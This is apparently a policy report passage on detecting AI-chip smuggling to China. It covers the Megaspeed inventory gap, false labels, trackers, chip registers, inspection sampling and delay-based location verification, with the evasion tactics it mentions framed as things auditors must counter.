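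The trace doesn't establish who moved the rack or when. Gigabyte's record ends with a delivery in late 2025 and the Shanghai record surfaced in November 2026, so the rack could have been moved at any point in about a year. The Malaysian customer might have sent it to China, or sold it to another firm that did. There should be a waybill for a crate weighing a tonne and a half, but an investigator wouldn't know which airline to ask or how the sender had described the contents.

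Shanghai Shuoyao says it is a service provider to Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose hardware Nvidia couldn't fully account for. The US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November over the risk of diversion. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Gigabyte won't say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

The trace depended on four conditions that no auditor could have arranged: the rack's holder borrowed against it, the paperwork included a serial number, reporters obtained the filings, and the warranty database was public. The trail was much weaker when one of these was missing. Shanghai Kezhan disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site, with model names that began with a Gigabyte prefix, but its documents gave no serial numbers. Loan filings also cover only hardware pledged as collateral, and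 after this story, borrowers with smuggled racks will presumably try to keep serial numbers out of them.

Tracing the Malaysian end of the trail didn't depend on luck, because Gigabyte already had the buyer's name in its records. It found the match within days once it had a reason to look. Gigabyte said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. It believes it kept sending small quantities of equipment to the same customer in the meantime.

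### False labels and false declarations

In both the invented shipment and the Shanghai case, the description of the goods was correct at the original sale. Smugglers can also falsify the description much earlier, so that the label on the box matches the paperwork but both are wrong.

In a case from Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025). Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers to disguise the goods and the recipients.

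Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. They allege that Gong's associates obtained the chips through straw purchasers, who pretended to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that didn't require a licence. They say workers at several US warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming a fake company, SANDKYAN, and that the export papers described the contents as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled goods for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

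If this is accurate, the chain of custody had already broken before the chips left the United States. The maker's records would have listed some of them as sold to an ordinary American customer. An auditor who searched the export filings for Nvidia chips would have missed the shipment, because the filings described something else. It would have been better to start from the domestic sales and ask the buyers to show the chips.

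Customs officers in Malaysia have found similar declarations on goods passing through. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports two seizures at Kuala Lumpur International Airport in 2026:

- **5 June:** 72 servers worth about $13 million, which the sender had declared as computer components and planned to ship onward without the required permit.
- **15 October:** 30 servers worth just over $12 million, in the airport's free trade zone, declared as ordinary electronic goods. They had come from one Asian country and were on their way to another.

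Officials suspect the same group in both cases and link it to at least five seizures. They have not disclosed the chip model, the intended recipient or the destination, so it isn't certain that the servers were going to China.

The servers in the October seizure were worth about $400,000 each, a high price for ordinary electronics. Customs software could flag such a price automatically, but the sender chooses what price to declare. Officers therefore need information from someone other than the sender, such as the weight recorded by the airline, an X-ray image or the factory's record of the sale. This information helps only if someone examines the shipment. Chinese sellers have told journalists that they relabel chips as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

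### Trackers in the boxes

A hidden tracking device can show where a shipment went even if all its papers are false. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), a Reuters report, cites two people with direct knowledge who said US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some chip shipments, but only in those under investigation that the authorities thought likely to end up in China. BIS typically takes part, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may too.

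US authorities have put trackers in shipments for decades. In 1985, customs officers intercepted a crate of controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Today, agents sometimes need only administrative approval, and sometimes get a warrant from a judge, which makes the results easier to use in a criminal case. Two people in the supply chain said that a 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

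A tracker could have supplied much of what is missing from the Shanghai case. It would give a date and a route, which an investigator could use to find the right waybill and the sender's name, although the tracker itself wouldn't identify the person responsible.

Smugglers know about the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for them, and US prosecutors have quoted a message telling a defendant to look for one carefully. A tracker in the packaging is also useless once someone has repacked the server, as the logistics firm in the Supermicro case allegedly did. Searching every server slows smugglers down, but the trackers work best against people who are careless or in a hurry.

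Reuters couldn't establish how often US authorities use trackers. Trackers are poorly suited to routine audits because agents have to install each one, monitor it and keep it secret. Companies may also not want to be associated with them. The Nation (Thailand)'s *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia told Reuters it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. Nvidia had good reason to say so, because China's internet regulator had summoned it a few weeks earlier over suspected "backdoors" in its chips.

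### A register with a notice at every resale

Most of the information in the Shanghai trace was already on file somewhere, and a central register would put it in one place. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose a BIS registry of serial numbers and owners, which officials could check against other reports to find inconsistencies.

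A register could work roughly as follows. The maker enters each chip's serial number at the factory, along with the server or rack that contains it and the name of the first buyer. When the machine is resold, the seller and the buyer each file a notice. The system accepts the transfer only if the seller is the recorded owner and the buyer confirms the sale, so a reseller can't name a company as the buyer without its knowledge. The owner also reports repairs and replacements so that the register doesn't accumulate entries for chips that no longer exist.

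The register has to list each chip. If it listed only racks, someone could remove the trays of chips from a rack in Malaysia and ship them abroad, leaving the frame and its serial number in place.

A register would have shown BIS the last reported owner of the GB300 rack as soon as its serial number surfaced, without waiting for Gigabyte to change its mind. BIS could also have asked that owner to produce the rack at any time during the year, and a seller could check that a customer still had its last delivery before sending the next one. The register wouldn't have stopped the rack from reaching Shanghai, because smugglers don't file notices. For the same reason, the listed owner might not have been involved in the smuggling.

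### What the November 2026 rule collects

The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries gives BIS some of this information. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives an unacceptable risk of diversion as the reason for choosing the five. A lawful resale from one Malaysian firm to another now requires an application naming both, and the requirement is stronger than a notice because BIS can refuse the application.

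BIS instead requires monthly reports for the exempt recipients, which have a US headquarters or parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whoever makes the transaction must report it, whether an exporter, a re-exporter or a seller within the country. According to National Law Review, each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the control category, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date.

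That list doesn't include serial numbers. All units of a model share a stock code, so if ten customers bought identical racks and one rack turned up in Shanghai, BIS couldn't tell from the reports which customer had bought it. Adding a field for serial numbers would fix this at very little cost, because the maker already has them.

The rule also ended the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, under which approved data centres could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. They had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Two months before this requirement ended, Avellar and Grunewald had pointed to it as a model that BIS could extend to others. Under the new rule, BIS learns more about who is buying chips in the five countries, but it no longer requires these data centres to record which chips they hold after delivery. It could restore much of this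 record-keeping by making an inventory log a condition of each new licence.

A smuggler can look for a country outside the five where the sale still doesn't need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, though presumably only after someone notices the problem. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule may arrive under the old terms within 30 days. An auditor who finds an unlicensed delivery to Malaysia in early December 2026 should therefore check when it set off before calling it a violation.

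### Cost, secrecy and foreign cooperation

Filing the notices would be cheap. If each one took an hour of a clerk's time at $50, it would add about 0.02 per cent to the price of a $264,108 server. Checking them would cost more. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the document review, but staff would still have to call resellers whose numbers don't match. CNAS compares BIS's annual budget for export enforcement, about $55 million, with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably made from three reported cases. A register would help that small staff decide whom to call, but it would also add to their work by turning up more cases to check.

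Resellers would object more to the loss of secrecy than to the paperwork. A reseller's customer list is much of its value, and a server builder that saw the list could approach the customers directly. The Malaysian buyer remained unnamed even after the press conference. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose its buyers in the country and share its customer checks. So even a government may not know who has the chips on its own territory.

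A register doesn't have to make companies' customers public. The warranty database that Bloomberg used gave the maker and model without naming the buyer. Prospective buyers could get a yes or no on whether the seller is a machine's recorded owner, while only BIS and the government of the country concerned could see the full history. Companies would still have to trust BIS with the data, and some foreign governments may dislike a US agency holding a list of their companies' computers.

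Foreign cooperation is the hardest part. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would help BIS cover re-exports, and like Gigabyte's own records, a register that covered only the first sale would have ended with the Malaysian customer. The United States has some leverage, since BIS threatens in the November rule to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has told its data centre operators to follow the rule, though its own law on re-exporting chips is separate. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, so honest buyers there have a reason to want a system for proving where their chips are.

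Without waiting for a treaty, makers could also refuse to repair a rack for anyone except its registered owner. They already look up serial numbers when a customer asks for a warranty repair. A buyer in Shanghai could pay someone else to fix the rack, but smuggled racks would be worth less, and honest resellers would have a commercial reason to file their notices.

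## Counting chips at the data centre

A post-delivery check is a visit or remote inspection to confirm that delivered chips are still where they should be. The inspector checks the chips against serial numbers from the sales and shipping records and lists any that nobody can produce.

### From the list to the machine

Before the visit, the maker or server builder gives the inspectors the serial number of every machine and chip it sold for the site. Avellar and Grunewald would also have the data centre send documents in advance, including the export licence, the end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, the receiving logs and a map of the racks. The data centre also names the staff who will show the inspectors around.

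The inspector then draws a random sample from the maker's list. In the invented shipment to Kuala Lumpur, eight of the 20 servers reached the data centre and 12 were flown on to Hong Kong. An inspector who picked any three servers from the racks would find three genuine machines and miss the diversion. If they instead drew three numbers from the list of 20 and asked to see those servers, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one was in Hong Kong. The host shouldn't learn which numbers are in the sample until the inspector is in the building.

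At the door, the inspector compares the people present with the names sent in advance. According to the Supermicro indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

The inspector next finds each server in the sample, reads its label and looks for signs that someone has moved or replaced it. They should also have the server opened, because a thief can take eight chips out of a case and leave the label untouched. Then they ask the staff to switch the server on. The replicas in the Supermicro case didn't work, so this step would have exposed them.

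The strongest test of which chips a server contains is attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Switching the server on is not enough, because a server full of older chips would also switch on. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first and using attestation for confirmation, because attestation takes more time.

None of this works on a server that is still in its box. The inspector can pick a few boxes from the list and have staff unpack the servers and start them on a test bench. A host could reasonably object to opening hundreds of boxes, but it has little excuse for refusing to open three. If the inspector puts a numbered seal on each box afterwards, the next visitor can see whether anyone has opened it since.

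Finally, the inspector photographs the equipment, with the time and location embedded in each image, and records every discrepancy along with the host's explanation. The report should list missing chips separately from those the host refused to show.

An inspector without a reliable list can still repeat the capacity test on site by checking whether the building has room for everything the company has bought.

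### The book balance

A sample can reveal that chips are missing. To work out how many, the auditor needs a book balance:

unaccounted for = received − lawfully removed − found

"Received" comes from the maker's sales records and customs. "Lawfully removed" covers chips the owner sold, re-exported with any required permission, sent back for repair or scrapped. "Found" is the number inspectors verified. For the invented shipment, 20 − 0 − 8 leaves 12 servers unaccounted for.

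All three figures need the same cut-off date and the same unit, and the auditor should do the sum separately for each chip model. If a company sent 200 B200s to China and bought 200 old H100s to replace them, its total would still balance, but its B200 count would be 200 short.

The three figures should also come from different parties, because a host that supplied all of them could make them match even if chips were missing. BIS can add up what exporters reported sending to a company, the buyer or repairer can confirm each removal, and the inspector counts the chips.

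### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and its customers include the Chinese technology group Alibaba. It split off from a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, in 2023. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Within two years it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traced most of Megaspeed's early purchases to Aivres, a California subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was an American company. It shipped the servers to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary in Malaysia. Speedmatrix's registered address was a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign.

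In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes. This worried US officials because some companies show inspectors their equipment and then ship it elsewhere, which is easier if it is still packed. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list. BIS agents and Singaporean police then made an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*.

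Nvidia did its own count, sending staff to 12 facilities that belonged to eight companies in three countries, and gave the inventories to BIS. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. It also said it had asked the US government whether to stop doing business with Megaspeed and had been told no. Nvidia later said it had already blocked sales to Megaspeed five months before that.

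Bloomberg compared Nvidia's inventories with customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia. In the passages that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed-owned machines holding about 86,000. The balance is:

136,000 − lawfully removed − 86,000 = 50,000 − lawfully removed

Up to 37 per cent of the chips were therefore unaccounted for.

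Nvidia's own total didn't show this gap. *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report published by Hindustan Times, explains that the figures Nvidia gave the government understated its sales to Megaspeed through hardware partners by the same 50,000. If the count of chips received leaves out the same chips as the count of chips found, the two counts match however many chips are missing.

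When Bloomberg pressed Nvidia about the difference, the company said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It wouldn't say how many chips it had found. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had none of Megaspeed's hardware.

The breakdown by model is also odd. According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, more than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centres. If so, around 80,000 of the 86,000 chips in the inventories were older models, but Megaspeed had imported fewer than 68,000 of those. Perhaps "more than half" refers to the chips' value. The customs records may also be incomplete, since they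 cover two countries and Nvidia visited sites in three. In that case, Megaspeed received more than 136,000 chips, and the gap between imports and inventories is larger than 50,000.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block list* reports a New York Times finding that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached Speedmatrix between October 2025 and February 2026, even though the firm was on Nvidia's no-sale list. Nvidia says the block is still in place and hasn't explained the shipments. Much of Megaspeed's hardware came from server builders, so blocking Nvidia's own sales would have achieved little unless the builders applied the block too.

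Accounts also differ on why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, blocked Megaspeed after it prevented some inspections of boxed servers. Hindustan Times reports that Teter had told a White House official a few months earlier that the reason was bad publicity about Alice Huang, who isn't related to Jensen Huang. The publicity about Megaspeed began in October 2025, so it can't explain a decision made in June 2025.

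The government's investigation had slowed by then. After Teter called the head of BIS in late summer 2025, BIS staff had to get approval before contacting Nvidia about the case, according to Bloomberg's sources. Late that year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement.

BIS added Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* quotes its reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS can list a company on that basis without establishing that it diverted anything. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports a dispute about the listing's reach. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it lacks the usual footnote extending such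 bans to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. Either way, the listing restricts new purchases but doesn't require anyone to count the chips Megaspeed already has.

Megaspeed denies diverting any chips. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had all carried out inspections or reviews and found no evidence of illegal transfers. The Malaysian minister said in November 2026 that his ministry had not opened an investigation, and the ministry did not answer when The Business Times asked whether it had made the checks Megaspeed described (*No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*). Megaspeed also says that Singapore's inquiry into alleged diversion ended earlier in 2026 with no action against it, but Singapore said in October that the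 company was still under investigation, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that the company didn't disclose how many it owns. The census could settle the matter if the lawyers start from the makers' serial numbers and publish a full accounting. If they start from Megaspeed's own inventory, they will repeat Nvidia's mistake. Their independence is also a concern because Megaspeed, the company under suspicion, is their client.

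At the Senate hearing in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports his testimony that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. That may well be true, but Nvidia wasn't in a good position to find proof because it couldn't look in all the boxes.

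### What could explain the gap

A gap in the book balance is evidence of smuggling only after the auditor has ruled out more mundane explanations, and Megaspeed's case has at least six.

| Innocent explanation | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The chips are in warehouses | Warehouse addresses, serial numbers for each box, and a random sample of boxes opened and switched on |
| They arrived after the count | The date of each site visit beside the date each shipment cleared customs |
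| Megaspeed lawfully moved them to another country | Any permit that the move needed, and import records at the other end |
| Another company owns them | The sale or finance contract, and confirmation from the new owner, who can show the chips |
| They failed and went back for repair | The maker's return records, by serial number |
| The customs total is wrong | The makers' own sales records, which list each machine once |

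Timing could explain much of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, the same month Nvidia said everything was in place. If they all arrived after the visits, the gap falls to about 32,000 chips, still nearly a quarter of the imports.

Repairs can explain only a small shortfall in a chip count. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre that replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, Megaspeed would have sent back about 600 of its 136,000 chips in a year.

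A lawful move abroad is possible but has become harder to believe. Since July 2025 a company has needed a permit to re-export advanced US chips from Malaysia. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia* reports that the Malaysian trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix one and is checking with customs whether any of its imports left the country. Speedmatrix therefore could not have lawfully exported the chips after July 2025, but most of the Blackwells arrived in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, so it had about two months in which it could have sent them to Indonesia, for example, without a Malaysian permit. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that the hardware left.

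The most plausible innocent explanation is Nvidia's own, that the chips were in a warehouse. Megaspeed had a habit of leaving servers in boxes, and in late 2025 it could also have been waiting for space. The Business Times reports that Bridge Data Centres had earmarked 68.4 megawatts for the company at a Malaysian site, enough for about 55,000 chips at the earlier estimate of 1.25 kilowatts each. But in February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that it had given that capacity to another cloud company. If 50,000 chips were in storage waiting for a site like this, an auditor would want to know where they went once it was no longer available.

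Nvidia could largely settle this by publishing the number of chips it found in the warehouses, or at least by giving BIS the serial numbers. Its refusal doesn't prove anything, since companies under investigation often say as little as they can. On the public evidence, though, a large part of the gap remains unexplained a year after Bloomberg found it. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence Megaspeed diverted the rack in Shanghai, so the rack doesn't settle the question.

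### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to examine 136,000 chips to discover that a third of them are missing. Suppose a share f of the chips on the list has gone. A single chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − f. If the inspector draws n chips, the probability that all of them are present is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

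1 − (1 − f)^n

For 95 per cent confidence, (1 − f)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f).

| Share missing | Chips to check for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 37 per cent | 7 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |

For small losses, dividing 3 by f gives nearly the same answer. The size of the fleet hardly matters unless it is small. If five of a site's 100 chips are missing, the inspector would need to check 45 chips instead of 59, because each chip accounted for raises the share of missing chips among those left to check.

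Seven chips is a small sample for a dispute worth billions of dollars. An inspector could have drawn seven serial numbers from the complete list of Megaspeed's imports and asked to see those chips within a day or two. If the company said three were in a warehouse, the inspector could have gone there.

An inspector who finds chips missing from a sample still doesn't know how many are missing overall. If two of the seven were missing, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 71 per cent, so the inspector would need to do a fuller count. If all 59 chips in a sample are present, the loss is probably below 5 per cent, but that could still mean almost 6,800 chips in a fleet of 136,000. An inspector would need to check about 4,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 100 were missing from a fleet that size.

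The formula also assumes things that a dishonest host will try to make untrue:

- **The list is complete.** A sample drawn from Nvidia's list of 86,000 catalogued chips could have come back perfect, since the other 50,000 weren't on it. Sampling from whatever the host puts on display has the same flaw.
- **The inspector draws chips one at a time.** Checking every chip in five racks of 72 looks like a sample of 360. But if the smuggler takes whole racks, it is really a sample of five, and with 1 per cent of the racks gone it has only a 5 per cent chance of finding a gap.
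- **The inspector can tell a fake from a real chip.** If they spot only half of the fakes, a sample of 59 has a 78 per cent chance of catching a 5 per cent loss, down from 95. If the fakes all come from the same good workshop, the inspector may miss every one.
- **Nothing moves during the check.** A company with 12 sites could drive servers from one to the next, a day ahead of the inspector. Visiting several sites at once prevents this, as does sealing the racks already checked.

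An honest host can also have chips missing. At the replacement rate in the American study, a sample of 299 drawn from a year-old list would include one or two chips that had failed and gone back to the maker. An inspector who treats every missing chip as a violation will therefore accuse nearly every honest host. The host should be able to produce a repair record for each returned chip, and the maker should have a matching one.

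### Visits, cameras, walkthroughs and returns

Avellar and Grunewald compare four ways of checking the chips. They rate the access each requires and how reliably it would detect a violation. The ratings are their own judgement and don't come from tests. They discuss cost but don't rate it.

| Method | Cost | Access rating | Effectiveness rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High: travel and many hours of staff time | Invasive | High | Staged equipment, false labels |
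| Fixed cameras | Lower than a visit, once someone has installed them | Relatively invasive, for the setup only | Medium | Fake video, chips out of view |
| Directed video walkthrough | Lower than a visit, with no installation | Relatively invasive | Medium | Fake video, staged equipment |
| Short-notice return request | No travel for inspectors, but secure storage and trained staff to receive the chips | Relatively invasive | High | Swapped serial numbers, replicas |

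The "High" rating for visits seems generous unless the inspector opens the servers, switches them on and runs attestation on the chips. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly prepared replicas for two visits. An inspector who only reads labels sees little more than a good camera would show.

At ten minutes a chip, checking a sample of 59 would take one inspector about ten hours and a sample of 299 about fifty, plus flights. Avellar and Grunewald therefore reserve visits for high-risk exports. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to close the gap in the agency's resources. Nvidia has more money, but only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance, The New York Times found.

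A visit also shows only where the chips were that day. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers installed chips in data centres abroad, waited for server companies to inspect them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Nvidia called the report far-fetched, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The method would have been simple, since a data centre operator that passes an inspection can usually expect months to go by before the next one.

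Fixed cameras are useful here because they keep recording after the inspector leaves. They can't identify a chip inside a server, so they work best for checking whether anyone removes chips that have already been counted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to monitor nuclear material in the same way.

The host could replace the real footage with a recording or an AI-generated video. In Avellar and Grunewald's design, each camera has a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so the auditor can tell which device the footage came from. Each camera is also in view of another, which would film anyone who interfered with it. Laser scanners around the racks could detect movement separately, so a cheat would have to fool both systems at once. The equipment isn't quite ready to order because IAEA-grade cameras aren't sold commercially, and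 although the researchers found an off-the-shelf model with suitable certificates, they couldn't confirm that it embeds the time and location in its footage.

In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives instructions over a live link. The auditor might ask them to turn left, open the third rack and hold a handwritten code next to a serial number. Unpredictable requests make it harder to use a prepared video, though real-time video generation is improving and will weaken this protection. The auditor can also ask the employee to switch on a server and have its chips attest, which makes the audit less dependent on the video. Walkthroughs are cheap enough to repeat every month, and they suit buildings where the owner won't allow permanent cameras.

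In a return request, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff check them and send them back. The owner has to use an established courier such as DHL, which makes it harder to send the chip from the wrong country. Someone with a chip in Shanghai could probably still fly it to Kuala Lumpur in two days and post it from there, but they would have to do this for whichever chip BIS chose, every time it made a request.

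No one has yet used return requests to enforce export controls, so the "High" rating for return requests is the least certain of the four. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS would also need a register of serial numbers and owners to draw from.

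They argue that the requests would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make when chips fail, but that fraction depends on the size of the fleet. A site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year at the rate in the American study, which covered only 1,056 chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent loss there, BIS would have to request 59 chips, more than doubling the number that staff pull out. In a fleet of 136,000, the same 59 requests would add about a tenth to the usual number of swaps.

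The requests would also be more disruptive with newer hardware. Nvidia's 72-chip racks hold the chips in trays of four, so sending in one chip may mean shutting down and removing the whole tray. BIS could lend the owner replacements from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, or ask for a whole tray and count it as one draw.

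## Having the chip report where it is

Delay-based location verification could cover much of the time between site visits. A computer at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. They are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how researchers from the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. A GPS receiver also works out its own position, so the auditor has to trust what it reports, whereas with the delay method the auditor does the measuring.

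### How the timing works

The method builds on attestation, the same proof of identity that an inspector can ask for on site. The chip signs messages with its secret key, called a private key, and a matching public key can check the signatures but can't produce them. To turn attestation into a location check, a trusted computer called a landmark server takes three steps:

1. It sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
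2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the public key.

The host can't prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time, and another computer can't produce it because it doesn't have the chip's key. A computer in Malaysia could forward the number to a chip in Shanghai and return the chip's answer, but the message would still have to travel to Shanghai and back.

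Most AI chips can't manage an internet connection alone, so the server's ordinary processor relays the messages. An unsigned implementation memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that this processor must never be able to copy the key or sign anything itself.

The message makes the trip twice, so the landmark server halves the time:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

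Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a signal takes one millisecond to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 100 km away. In a vacuum light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km. The fibre limit suits ordinary internet traffic, but the vacuum limit is safer because no signal can travel faster, even over a radio or laser link.

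The time the chip takes to sign the number also adds to the measured delay. If signing takes ten milliseconds, the fibre limit grows by 1,000 km, so the software has to respond quickly.

### A chip declared in Johor

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and an auditor tests it from a landmark server in Singapore. The table gives the shortest physically possible round-trip time from three places.

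| Where the chip is | Distance from the server | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 50 km | 0.5 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Hainan, the nearest Chinese province | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

If the answer arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km by the fibre figure and within 450 km by the vacuum figure. Either way, it isn't in China. The company can't fake this by adding equipment to its network, because that can only slow the answer down.

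An auditor who wants to rule out the whole of China must use the distance to Hainan. An answer in 18 milliseconds would rule out Shanghai, but the chip could still be in Hainan if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

A fast answer doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor, because Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 450 km of Singapore. Since November 2026 a company has generally needed a licence to move a controlled chip from Johor to Singapore, but this test wouldn't detect the move. It also wouldn't detect a sale to another company in the same building.

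Several landmark servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a system that located computers to within 100 km across much of the area tested, and was designed to work even if some servers are dishonest. Accuracy of 100 km is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not the building.

Johor is an easy case because it is far from China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so ruling out the mainland would require a chip there to reply to a local server in little more than a millisecond. An auditor there would need landmark servers very close to the data centres, and perhaps more site visits.

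### Why a slow answer proves little

Now suppose the answer from the Johor chip takes 45 milliseconds. The formula then gives a maximum distance of 4,500 km, so the chip could be in Shanghai, or it could still be in Johor behind a congested connection.

Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

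The same report tests the method on real internet delays. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, one way. A signal can travel at most 933 km through fibre in that time, which makes a location in China implausible. A message from Shanghai to Osaka took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although the two cities are only about 1,400 km apart. The test therefore couldn't rule out that the second chip was in China, but it couldn't confirm it either.

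If auditors use the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip rises to about 1,400 km, just far enough to reach Shanghai, so an honest owner in Tokyo would fail this stricter test. The researchers expect such failures to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

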